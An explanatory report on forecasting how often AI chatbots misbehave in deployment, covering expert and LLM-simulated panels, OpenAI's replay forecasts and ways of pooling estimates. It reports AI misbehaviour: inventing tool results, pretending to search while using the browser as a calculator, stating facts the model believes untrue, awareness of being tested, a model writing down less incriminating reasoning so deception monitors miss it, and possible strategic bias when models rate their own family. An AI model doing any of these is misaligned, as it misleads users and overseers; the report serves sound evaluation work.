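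A developer could give the experts a much firmer baseline than SaferAI's, which came from other forecasters, by using the measured failure rate of the last release in use. To find out how much that number influences the experts' estimates, it could ask half the panel for a first estimate before revealing it. Past releases would also supply the calibration questions that both studies lacked.

The last change is to ask experts for fewer estimates. SaferAI's experts took weeks to give fifty estimates over two rounds, which is too long just before a release. Asking about three possible test results for each of three kinds of failure would require nine estimates, which a panel could give in an afternoon if it had already agreed on what counts as a failure.

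## Language models as members of the expert panel

SaferAI's nine human experts needed weeks to assess a single kind of attack, so it used a language model in their place for the other eight kinds. If such estimates can be trusted, a developer could run a panel for every kind of failure in every release.

### How a simulated panel works

In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) tested a panel made up of one language model prompted five times, each with a different *persona*, a short description of an expert for the model to imitate. For cyberattacks, the personas included a network defender, a malware analyst and a compliance officer.

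Each persona gets the same question and evidence and gives an estimate with reasons, without seeing the other answers. Another language model, the mediator, summarises the spread of the estimates and the main arguments for higher and lower values, without attributing them. Each persona then revises or confirms its estimate, and the analyst takes the mean or median. Repeating SaferAI's two-hour pilot this way with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took five minutes and cost $1.69.

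### Scores the panel could be checked against

Nobody knows the true odds of a cyberattack, so Lorenz and Fritz also tested their panels on known quantities. Other researchers had published AI agents' success rates on three security tests. Lorenz and Fritz hid one rate at a time and asked a panel to estimate it from the rest. An agent's failure rate is one minus its success rate, so this task is close to forecasting a failure rate, though in tests rather than in deployment.

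Panels running on GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, both since superseded, were wrong by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points on average. Guessing the average of the visible rates gave errors of 12 to 20 points. The correlation between estimates and true rates was between 0.71 and 0.97 with nothing removed, but fell to between −0.40 and 0.30 when the researchers removed the names of the agents and tests.

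The negative correlations are less surprising than they seem, because hiding a high rate lowers the average of the remaining rates. Anyone who guesses near that average will therefore guess lower for the best agents than for the others. Cooke made the same criticism of leaving out one calibration question at a time.

Most of the improvement came from giving the panels the agents' names, which suggests that the panels relied heavily on the models' prior information about those agents. An unreleased model has no reputation for a panel to use. On one test, the panels' largest errors came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent they could see, as new releases often do.

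An error of five percentage points is small when success rates range from 0% to 90%, but an estimate with that error is useless for a failure that occurs in 4 of every 100,000 replies. The personas' plausible ranges contained the true rate only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the test. Lorenz and Fritz warn against treating these ranges as confidence intervals.

### Close on probabilities, far apart on counts

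In the repeat of SaferAI's pilot, GPT-5.1's estimates differed by an average of 5 percentage points from those of Group A, the more worried of the two human groups. Groups A and B differed by 16.6 points. The model therefore agreed closely with the three people in Group A but disagreed with Group B, and nobody knows which group was right.

SaferAI's own simulated experts were five personas run on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Murray and colleagues first checked, among other things, that the model's estimates responded sensibly to stronger attackers and better defences. They then compared its estimates for the ransomware attack with those of their human panel. The model's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never differed by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower than the humans', by up to 70%.

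Lorenz and Fritz asked their own panels about the same attack. The table gives the median answers for the most capable AI that the experts considered.

| | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attempts a year for the humans, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 158,000 for Opus. Opus's estimates of quantities were therefore far above the human experts', while another Claude model's were often well below them, so an analyst cannot correct model estimates by simply doubling them.

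A low failure rate behaves more like a count than a bounded probability, so the models' good record of estimating probabilities is weak evidence that they can estimate a deployment ratio.

### Uncertainty that does not grow

The human experts' distributions for total damage had longer tails when the assumed AI was more capable, but the simulated experts' distributions did not. The simulated experts' uncertainty was similar at all three levels of capability and smallest at the middle one, which represented the best AI of the time. If a developer asked simulated experts about a chatbot with an entirely new tool, their intervals might be no wider than for a routine update.

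Narrow intervals also distort averages. For two of the nine attacks, the simulated experts' answers implied that the best AI of the time would reduce the expected damage. Their written reasons included the possibility that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers, but Murray and colleagues also attribute this result to the intervals. The estimates for attacks without AI had long tails, and the model often replaced them with narrower, more symmetrical ranges.

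The same thing could happen with a chatbot. Ana's distribution for its failure rate in use has a median of 8 per 100,000 replies and a mean of about 11. If a simulated expert kept her median but used an interval as narrow as Ben's, the mean would fall to about 8. The chatbot would look safer without any new evidence that it was.

### Five personas are not five experts

Five personas on one model draw on the same training, unlike human experts, who bring different experience to a panel. In the ransomware study, Lorenz and Fritz found that first estimates differed by 2.4 percentage points between personas on the same model and by 4.8 points between models given the same persona. After the mediator's summary, the gap between personas shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models narrowed only to 4.4.

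If k experts' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they are worth about

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent experts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applies this to nine language-model judges that labelled 1,000 items. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth only 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, when independent judges with the same error rates would have been expected to share fewer than one such mistake. If the correlation between personas were 0.8, five would be worth 1.2 experts, and no number of them would be worth more than 1.25.

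This removes most of the benefit of pooling. The Skua experts' pool contained nearly every true value mainly because some guessed low and others high. Suppose five people give medians of 2, 5, 8, 14 and 30 failures per 100,000 replies, each with a 90% interval from about 0.6 to 1.6 times the median. If each person's uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the 90% interval of their equally weighted pool runs from 1.6 to 37. Five personas with the same relative uncertainty and medians of 7, 7.5, 8, 8.5 and 9 give a pooled interval of 4.8 to 13, almost the same as the middle persona's own interval.

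Feedback can also remove the only useful disagreement on a panel. SaferAI's worksheet on ransoms listed the share of victims who pay (30%) and the average payment among those who do ($550,000). The experts were supposed to start from $550,000, and the humans did. Four of the five personas on each model instead started from $165,000, the average over all victims. The fifth persona on Opus read the question correctly and answered $575,000 for the least capable AI. After the mediator reported that one expert was notably higher than the rest, this persona cut its estimate to $275,000 because the estimate was an outlier. The fifth persona on GPT-5.1 kept its answer and correctly suggested that the others had read the question differently.

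The researchers found the cause in the models' reasoning traces, reworded the question and ran it again. Every persona then started within 6% of $550,000. A human panel can rarely be reconvened to fix one sentence, so an organiser could test each question on a few models to find ambiguous wording before any human expert sees it.

Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty from the spread of first-round answers and from disagreement between different base models. This is better than using the final spread, but disagreement between models doesn't necessarily reflect differences in what they know. *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts* (2026) gave several models the same personas and the same security survey. The models rarely agreed with one another or with the human experts, and a single model's answers were not fully reproducible. The human experts had no consensus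 either, so the models' failure to match them proves little. But if the models' disagreement is random, including them would widen the spread of the pooled estimates without adding information.

### Level with professionals, except perhaps in the tails

On ordinary forecasting questions, the best AI systems are now about as good as the best people. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) still found the leading models well behind experts. In September 2026, two AI systems took the top places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines, according to *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (The Straits Times).

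In the newest comparison, from December, Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* reports that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. The gap had been 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12 points, so including the weaker bots made the team's score much worse. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* also finds rough equality on the institute's own test, though the institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them.

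These results may not carry over to conditional questions, which are about what will happen if something else does. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, a blog post from November 2026, says that AI systems did significantly worse on such questions about a year earlier, and that experts expect gradual improvement. A developer asks conditional questions when it wants to know what the failure rate in deployment would be for each of three possible test results, but once it has its test result, it can ask an ordinary question about the first 30 days of use.

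Most forecasting contests also reveal little about tails. In *Is Capability a Liability?*, Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) had about 30 models forecast how various series of numbers would continue, giving five quantiles from 10% to 90%. On measles outbreaks in American states between 1928 and 1962, more capable models did better two weeks ahead but worse 20 weeks ahead, mainly because of their 90% quantiles. Stronger models recognised the accelerating growth and projected it further, so their upper quantiles were much too high when the outbreak ended.

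The effect appeared where growth accelerated and might suddenly reverse, as in epidemics, housing bubbles and hyperinflation. It did not appear for influenza, or for artificial series that grew in a straight line before a crash. Telling the models that the numbers were COVID-19 cases reversed the effect, but naming the country's inflation crisis made no difference. In one forecast of Brazilian prices, Claude Opus 4.6's output mentioned that a currency reform could stop the inflation, but the forecast still followed the trend, and its median was about seven million times too high.

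Scores on yes-or-no questions don't reveal such errors. Suppose two models each give a 15% chance that a chatbot's failure rate will exceed 20 per 100,000, and the true rate is 8. They get the same score on that question, even if one has a 90% quantile of 30 and the other has 300. The *pinball loss* is a standard score for quantiles. When a 90% quantile is too high, the loss is 0.1 × (quantile − true value), or 2.2 for the first model and 29.2 for the second.

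A chatbot's false search claims probably don't spread like measles, but a new jailbreak might, as users copy it from one another until the developer blocks it. For that kind of failure, a strong model's upper quantile could be far too high and delay a release needlessly. SaferAI's simulated experts erred in the opposite direction, so an analyst needs to test the tails of a model's estimates on the kind of failure being estimated.

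### Asking a model about its own family

A language model on a failure-rate panel may be assessing a system closely related to itself. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), the report of an expert workshop, calls this epistemic circularity. If a flaw in training leads a chatbot to report searches it never ran, a model with the same training may overlook that flaw when it lists what could go wrong.

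The report also warns that more capable models might come to bias their estimates strategically. The workshop did not observe this, but developers can test for it. They could ask a Claude model and a GPT model to estimate known failure rates for past releases of both families. If the Claude model gives half the true rate for all the releases, it is generally optimistic and the analyst can allow for that. If it does so only for Claude releases, and the GPT model gets those right, the developer should not use the Claude model to estimate failure rates for its own family.

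As with the developer's own staff, the remedy is to include outsiders, in this case models from other companies. The workshop report favours combining models with human experts, partly because policymakers may distrust an estimate that comes from models alone.

### Scoring a model as one expert

Calibration questions work for a model just as they do for a person, and the same formula gives the model's statistical accuracy. If four of 20 true rates fell below the model's 90% intervals, four fell above them, and the other 12 fell inside, split evenly around its medians, its statistical accuracy would be about 0.006, which is poor, though many human experts have scored lower.

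The answers must not be in the model's training data or available for it to look up. Lorenz and Fritz checked for memorised answers in two ways. When they asked for the success rates on one test without supplying any evidence, the errors were about three to four times as large as the panels', so recall could not explain the panels' accuracy. They also looked at results published after each model's training data ended, and the errors rose only slightly, from 4.5 to 5.3 points for GPT-5.1 and from 4.9 to 6.7 for Opus.

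The second check is stronger, since a model may recognise a number that it cannot recall unprompted. The safest calibration questions are about failure rates that the developer measured after the model's training ended and never published. Unlike a person, a model can answer hundreds of questions without getting tired, and the analyst can erase its memory between them. But a hundred failure rates from five releases share causes, so they may be worth far fewer than a hundred independent questions. The calibration score also applies only to one version of the model with one set of instructions, so the analyst must repeat the exercise when either changes.

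A model that scores well should still count as one expert. In an equally weighted pool of four people and five personas of the same model, the model would have 56% of the weight. If the analyst first averages the personas' distributions into one, the model would have 20%.

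## OpenAI's forecasts of misbehaviour compared with deployment

Human experts and language models both need calibration questions that resemble the real task. For a failure-rate panel, the best questions would be about rates that a developer forecast and then measured in use. OpenAI published such rates for 20 kinds of misbehaviour in June 2026, when Williams and colleagues compared simulated rates with real ones. The forecasts came directly from test counts, without an expert panel, so the study measures how far a realistic test's estimate is from the real rate, but not how well anyone could have predicted that error.

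### Replaying old conversations

The researchers randomly sampled recent ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. A language model graded the replies for each kind of misbehaviour, and the share it flagged was the forecast. After release, the same grader labelled the new model's replies in real conversations.

Eleven of the behaviours concern harmful content or sensitive conversations, such as harassment or encouraging a user to depend on the chatbot. The other nine include inventing tool results and claiming to work in the background. The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, between August 2025 and March 2026.

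Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind, as those for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. The team registered a first set for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release, then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. Nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the next day, but the final forecasts still came too late to inform the release.

### Close on most behaviours

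Across 60 forecasts for three models, the correlation between forecast and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 replies would be about 7 or 15. The 20 published pairs of forecast and observed rates for GPT-5.4 have the same median error, and 15 of those forecasts were within a factor of two of the observed rate.

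| Behaviour (rates per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventing or misstating tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Stating facts the model's reasoning marks as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
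| Using the browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The correlation is weaker evidence of forecasting skill than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation between forecast rates and rates in deployment is about 0.88, and using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast gives 0.87.

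The simulation did better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. The researchers compared it with OpenAI's *challenging prompts*, a test made of real messages that had led earlier models to misbehave. Among 13 cases in which the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 and the challenging prompts in 7. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concerned extremism, where the prompts produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change in either direction.

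Challenging prompts are also much harder to turn into a failure rate. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed violence in 16.9% of replies to these prompts and sexual content in 6.7%, while the rates in deployment were 14 and 110 per 100,000. The deployment rate was therefore about 1/1,200 of the challenging-prompt rate for violence and 1/60 for sexual content. An expert who applied one behaviour's ratio to the other would be wrong by a factor of 20.

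### The last model's rate did as well

The simplest forecast is that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the median error of this forecast was also about a factor of 1.5, and its worst error was a factor of 5, compared with 21 for the simulation. The researchers had preregistered the hypothesis that the simulation would be more accurate, but the data did not support it (p = 0.66).

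The scoring rule is part of the reason. It measures how improbable each forecast made the observed count, so common behaviours dominate the score. The simulation lost about 40 times as much on untrue facts, where its forecast was too low by a factor of 2.5, as on extremism, where it was off by a factor of 3.5. Its losses on untrue facts and the calculator trick outweighed its large gain on tool results.

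Williams and colleagues add that many rates barely changed between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, while the simulation introduces its own errors. The previous model's rate was closer to the real rate for 6 of the 9 behaviours whose rate changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the simulation was closer for 8 of the 11 that changed by more.

The second result is weaker evidence for simulation than it seems, because it covers only behaviours for which the last model's rate turned out to be wrong by a factor of at least 1.5. Before release, a developer doesn't know which behaviours those will be, but does know where the simulation disagrees with the last model's rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of at least 1.5 on eight behaviours, and each was closer to the deployment rate on four.

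So a developer should give experts both numbers. A panel has little to add when the numbers agree, but when they differ, somebody has to judge whether the model has changed or the simulation is faulty.

### The forecast that was 21 times too low

OpenAI uses the term *calculator hacking* for a behaviour that began with GPT-5.1. The model uses its browser tool to do arithmetic but behaves as if it had searched the web, much like the false search claims in the chatbot example. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies for GPT-5.4, but the real rate was 35.2.

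To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. This ruled out differences in the model or the conversations, so any remaining gap had to come from the simulated environment. The environment turned out to be the main source of the largest errors, and with a perfect one the worst error would have been about 2.5. They suspect that most of the problem came from generating replies with different software from the public product's, which they have since corrected.

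The explanation is plausible, but it would not have helped anyone spot the problem in time. A developer can run a similar check before release by replaying the old model's conversations with the old model itself, whose real rate is already known. If a replay with GPT-5.2 had produced far fewer than 11 cases per 100,000, the low forecast for GPT-5.4 would have looked suspicious. An expert might also have asked why the misbehaviour would become six times rarer when nobody could name a change that would reduce it.

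Tools will remain hard to simulate because their results depend on websites and files that keep changing. Real tools also break, and unexpected tool failures often cause misbehaviour. A replay in which every search works could miss the misbehaviour that failed searches cause, even if it reproduced the users' messages perfectly.

The models' awareness of being tested is a less likely cause of the errors. A detector classified 5.1% of GPT-5.2's simulated conversations as tests, almost the same share as of its real conversations and a far smaller share than of traditional tests. GPT-5.2 reasoned about how it was being graded or overseen in 0.08% of simulated conversations and 0.12% of real ones, compared with 62% and 76% of cases in two groups of traditional alignment tests.

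### Replaying public conversations

Outsiders can't replay OpenAI's private conversations, so the researchers also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations with older ChatGPT models from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of these with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts based on recent private conversations. In 64% of comparisons between two models, the WildChat forecasts were right about which would misbehave more.

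In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion study of five models, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) found that 95% of the forecasts from WildChat were within a factor of 11 of the real rate. This margin is wide, but an outside expert without access to the company's data would otherwise have little to base an estimate on.

Forecasts from WildChat were much worse for six behaviours connected with tools and longer tasks. Their errors averaged about 37 times those for the other behaviours, probably because of a few extreme misses. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. Such conversations provide little evidence of how a model will behave in long tasks that use many tools.

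Outside graders also usually cannot read a model's private reasoning. When Sheahan and Carroll hid this reasoning from their grader, the average error on misleading behaviour rose only from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but the error on concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. An outside panel should therefore trust public-data forecasts more for harassment than for behaviours that depend on what the model knew.

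### A reference distribution for the deployment ratio

Dividing each observed rate by its forecast gives a deployment ratio for replay tests. GPT-5.4's 20 ratios range from 0.7 to 21, with a median of 1.2, and the middle half lie between about 0.9 and 2. Experts could start from this distribution and adjust it for what they know about a particular release.

Nearly all the large errors were in the dangerous direction, with forecasts that were too low. Williams and colleagues list 38 pairs of forecasts and outcomes, 20 for GPT-5.4 and 18 for the two models before it. The real rate was more than twice the forecast in ten pairs and less than half the forecast in none. If an expert's range for the ratio of the real rate to the forecast in a replay test extends equally far above and below 1 on a logarithmic scale, the expert should be able to explain why this pattern will not continue.

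A bell curve fitted to the logarithms of GPT-5.4's 20 ratios has a 90% interval from 0.4 to 5.5. Leaving out one behaviour, calculator hacking, narrows the interval to between 0.6 and 3.0, and under that fit a ratio of 21 would have a chance of less than one in a million. Twenty ratios are enough for a rough estimate of the middle of the distribution, but too few for a reliable estimate of its tail.

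The ratios for nine kinds of disallowed content show why it can be a mistake to use only the last release's ratio for the same behaviour.

| Content | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Hate | 1.9 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Sexual content | 0.8 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Violence | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 1.4 | 4.0 | 1.0 |
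| Non-violent wrongdoing | 1.1 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Self-harm | 0.9 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Extremism | 1.5 | 0.6 | 3.5 |

Multiplying each GPT-5.4 forecast by the GPT-5.2 ratio would have improved the forecast for harassment and worsened the other eight. The harassment forecasts seem to have a stable bias that a formula could correct. Most of the other ratios change too much between the two models for this to work, partly because of chance. A forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 for extremism or self-harm is based on a handful of replies at most.

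The spread of past ratios is a better guide than the latest ratio. The 18 ratios for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 range from 0.6 to 4.0, and all nine of GPT-5.4's ratios for the same content fall within that range. But the ratio for calculator hacking, which depends on a tool, is 21, so experts who relied on past ratios for harmful content would have been falsely reassured about it.

### The same pairs as calibration questions

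An organiser could ask, "In replayed conversations, this grader flagged harassment in 36.5 of every 100,000 replies by GPT-5.4. What rate did it flag in the second and third weeks of public use?" The answer is 63.4 per 100,000. This question closely matches the target question for a new release, as the classical model requires.

Suppose Ana and Ben had given their earlier ranges for each of the 20 GPT-5.4 ratios. Ana's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles were 0.5, 2 and 8, so her intervals would have contained 19 of the 20 ratios. Ben's quantiles were 1.3, 2 and 3, so his would have contained six. Ana's statistical accuracy would have been 0.03, because only five ratios were above her median of 2. Ben's would have been less than one in a billion.

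Ana's score shows how calibration questions can help even a cautious expert. Her intervals were wide enough, but she usually overestimated how much worse real use would be than the replay. She could keep her upper limit and lower her median.

These 20 questions provide less evidence than 20 independent ones would, because they share a model, a grader and a simulation. If correcting for this halved their effective number, Ana's accuracy would rise to 0.22, but Ben's would still be only about 3 in 100,000. The full set of 60 pairs covers only three releases, and the researchers have since changed the simulation, so the old ratios may be a poor guide to the next one.

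These pairs are suitable for practice but not for setting weights, because OpenAI has published the answers. To set weights, a developer can use unpublished pairs from its own records.

All the pairs come from one company's chatbot. They leave out business customers, developers who use the API, conversations with attached files, and users who opted out of letting their data be used to improve models. A different company's users and safeguards could produce quite different ratios, and nobody can estimate that variation from OpenAI's data alone.

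The researchers also simulated agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. They replayed about 120,000 coding tasks by OpenAI staff, with another model imitating the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to tell the real run from the simulated one chose wrongly 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had access to the original run, the code and past tool responses.

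That is good evidence of realism, and replays of GPT-5.4 also reproduced its real rates of misbehaviour fairly well. But the replays tested an old model on its own tasks. The study gives forecasts for the newer GPT-5.5 but no outcomes. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as its predecessor in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. Neither result can be used as a calibration question without rates from real use.

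Forecasts can also match outcomes because the grader misses the same failures in both. OpenAI's graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and the company found that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to write down incriminating information. A panel estimating total harm needs a separate estimate of what the grader misses, perhaps from people who check a sample of replies by other means.

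### Failures too rare to appear in a replay

Replay cannot directly measure very rare failures, such as the paper's example of a catastrophe that happens once in ten million conversations. If a developer simulates one million conversations and finds no failures, it can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 3 in a million, 30 times the rate in the example.

Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from conversations in which failures are likely, then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a failure occurs in one in ten million conversations, and always in a risky 1% of them. A replay of one million risky conversations would then contain about ten failures, a rate of 1 in 100,000. The developer would multiply this rate by 1% to get the overall rate of one in ten million. This works only if the developer knows which conversations are risky. Old conversations may also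 contain nothing that triggers a failure caused by a new tool.

Another approach extrapolates from near misses. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere measure the probability, p, that each test prompt produces the bad behaviour, even if no sampled reply shows it. They convert this into a risk score,

ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of how rare such scores are. If the points lie on a straight line, the line can be extended to prompts too rare for the test.

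For example, suppose 1 prompt in 100 has a p of at least 10⁻⁶ and 1 in 1,000 has a p of at least 10⁻⁴. The exponent falls by a third, from 6 to 4, when the prompt is ten times rarer. If the line stays straight, it falls by a third again at each further tenfold step, to 2.67 for 1 prompt in 10,000 and 1.78 for 1 in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 prompts would therefore produce the behaviour about 1.7% of the time, although no test prompt did so more than about 0.01% of the time.

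This forecasts the probability of failure, p, for the worst prompt rather than the overall failure rate. One prompt in 100,000 with a p of 1.7% adds only about one failure per six million replies. To get the overall rate, an analyst has to average p over all prompts, including the many with a lower p.

The original tests used 100 to 1,000 test prompts to forecast behaviour on up to 90,000 simulated deployment prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. These results are encouraging, but the same automated generator produced both sets of prompts, which should make the test prompts unusually representative of the simulated deployment.

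Misbehaviour was harder to forecast on natural prompts. In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (May 2026), Schwarzer and Niekum applied the method to eleven language models, using real WildChat prompts marked as toxic. The behaviour they forecast was starting a reply with an offensive word. For every model, the typical forecast from 44 test prompts was too low at some deployment sizes. At each model's worst deployment size, the real probability was 5 to 246 times the forecast. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to predict.

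These factors exaggerate the usual error, since they come from each model's worst deployment size and a very small test. The error can also change direction. When Schwarzer and Niekum forecast a similar score for one of the models, the average forecast was too low from 1,000 prompts and too high from 25,000. So the study does not support multiplying every such forecast by 10 or 100, but it does show that a line through the highest scores can badly understate the risk even when the test and deployment prompts come from the same collection.

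One cause is a rare kind of prompt that the test happens to lack. If 1 prompt in 300 belongs to an especially dangerous kind, a test of 44 prompts has an 86% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 900 has a 95% chance of containing at least one. The line then describes the ordinary prompts well but can't be used to predict the most harmful one, and neither can a better curve through the same points.

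Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model instead, by training it so that its highest risk scores lie closer to a straight line. On the toxic prompts, a gentle version of this training cut the squared forecast error to about a third. Models trained with an earlier version stopped giving usable replies, and many of their replies were mostly asterisks, although the results had at first looked far better. Anyone who trains a model to be predictable therefore needs to check its behaviour with measures not used in training.

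Experts are more useful for identifying the kinds of prompt a test misses than for extrapolating the trend. An organiser can ask them which situations will occur in use but not in the test, and how common each will be. If one conversation in a million involves such a situation and the model fails in a tenth of those, that situation alone produces one failure per ten million conversations. The experts have to estimate how common the situation is, but the developer can measure how often the model fails in it by writing a few hundred such conversations and running them before release.

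## A worked elicitation from test failures to a prior

After counting its test failures and recruiting experts, a developer must still decide how to combine the experts' answers and which probability distribution to fit to them. These choices can change its decision about a release.

In this invented example, a company is about to release an office assistant that reads email and shares documents. A failure is sending a confidential document to someone who should not have it. The company tested the assistant on 60,000 tasks, a fair sample of what people asked of the previous version. It failed 6 times, a rate of 10 per 100,000. The company will postpone the release if there is more than a 4% chance that the failure rate in use will exceed 100 per 100,000, which would require a deployment ratio above 10.

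Three experts privately give their 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles for the ratio. The analyst fits a lognormal distribution to each expert's answers, as the Reactor Safety Study did with its ranges, and calculates the probability that the ratio exceeds 10. Expert B's median is 1.5, and the fitted σ (the standard deviation of the logarithm) is 0.98. On the log scale, a ratio of 10 is therefore ln(10/1.5)/0.98 = 1.94 standard deviations above the median, so the probability of a ratio above 10 is 2.6%.

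| Expert | 5% | 50% | 95% | σ | Chance of a ratio above 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 0.42 | 1 in 40 million |
| B | 0.3 | 1.5 | 7.5 | 0.98 | 2.6% |
| C | 0.2 | 2 | 20 | 1.40 | 12.5% |

Expert A gave a 5% chance of a ratio above 2. A never gave the 1 in 40 million chance of a ratio above 10, which follows from the bell curve.

### Pooling the three experts

With equal weights, the pooled chance of a ratio above 10 is 5.0%, the average of the last column, so the company would postpone. C's answer accounts for more than four-fifths of the 5.0%.

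To calculate performance weights, suppose each expert has also answered ten calibration questions about earlier releases. The table shows where the true values fell. The information scores are assumed.

| Expert | Below 5% | 5% to 50% | 50% to 95% | Above 95% | Statistical accuracy | Information | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0.014 | 1.9 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0.68 | 0.9 | 69% |
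| C | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0.55 | 0.5 | 31% |

Half of A's intervals missed, so A falls below a cut-off of 0.05 and gets no weight. The pooled chance is then 0.69 × 2.6% + 0.31 × 12.5% = 5.7%. The cut-off hardly matters here, because without it A would have 3% of the weight and the pooled chance would be 5.5%.

The full classical model often gives one expert all the weight. If that expert were B, the chance would be 2.6% and the company would release. If it were C, the chance would be 12.5%. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical appendix on the method, explains that a zero weight does not mean rejecting an expert, because the remaining experts already capture that expert's input. This is true of A, whose whole range lies inside B's, but it would not be true of C if B had all the weight.

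The appendix also explains why analysts do not simply choose the weights that give the pool the highest score. On real data, those weights generally do not reflect how well each expert did, and experts could try to manipulate the result.

So far the analyst has used bell curves. The classical model's convention is instead to spread probability evenly between the quantiles, and here its range stops at a ratio of 31.7. This gives an 8.2% chance of a ratio above 10 with equal weights and 8.5% with performance weights. Changing the curve moved the answer by about three percentage points, compared with less than one for changing the weights.

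### Averaging the quantiles instead

Many analysts average the experts' quantiles instead of their distributions. Averaged on a logarithmic scale, the three experts' quantiles are 0.31, 1.44 and 6.7. The chance of a ratio above 10 then falls to 1.9%, so the company would release the system.

The equally weighted pool has almost the same 5% quantile, 0.31, but its 95% quantile is 10.1. Averaging quantiles gives a narrower result because it discards the disagreement between experts. *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence* (Cooke, 2022) proves that the spread of a quantile average does not depend on how far apart the experts are. If C had given 20, 200 and 2,000 instead of 0.2, 2 and 20, the experts would disagree far more, but the averaged distribution would move upwards and stay exactly as wide on the logarithmic scale.

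"Average the quantiles" is also an incomplete instruction, because the analyst could average either the ratios or their logarithms. If the analyst averages the ratios, C's 20 dominates, the 95% quantile is 9.8, and the chance of a ratio above 10 is 4.9%, so the same three answers lead to the opposite decision.

Cooke compared the methods on the calibration questions of 49 studies. A statistical test at the 5% level rejected the accuracy of the quantile average in 28 studies, the equally weighted pool in 2, and the performance-weighted pool in 3. Cooke tested the performance weights on the same questions used to set them, which favors those pools but doesn't affect the comparison between the other two methods. The quantile averages were about twice as informative as the equally weighted pools, but less accurate.

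*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?*, a 2013 paper by Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, provides contrary evidence. In professional forecasts of economic growth and inflation, the quantile average did better than the pool both when the pool was overconfident and when it was underconfident. But economic forecasters, unlike experts on a new product, answer the same questions repeatedly and learn the results, so they may disagree mostly because of small random errors.

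A linear pool treats each expert's distribution as a possible account of the world and keeps the differences between them, while a quantile average treats the experts as noisy readings of one correct distribution and cancels the differences out. This distinction is the best guide to choosing a method when nobody can check the methods against outcomes. *Context-dependent representation of within- and between-model uncertainty* (Howerton, Runge and colleagues, 2023), which studies how to combine epidemic forecasts, recommends choosing a method according to what the disagreement means.

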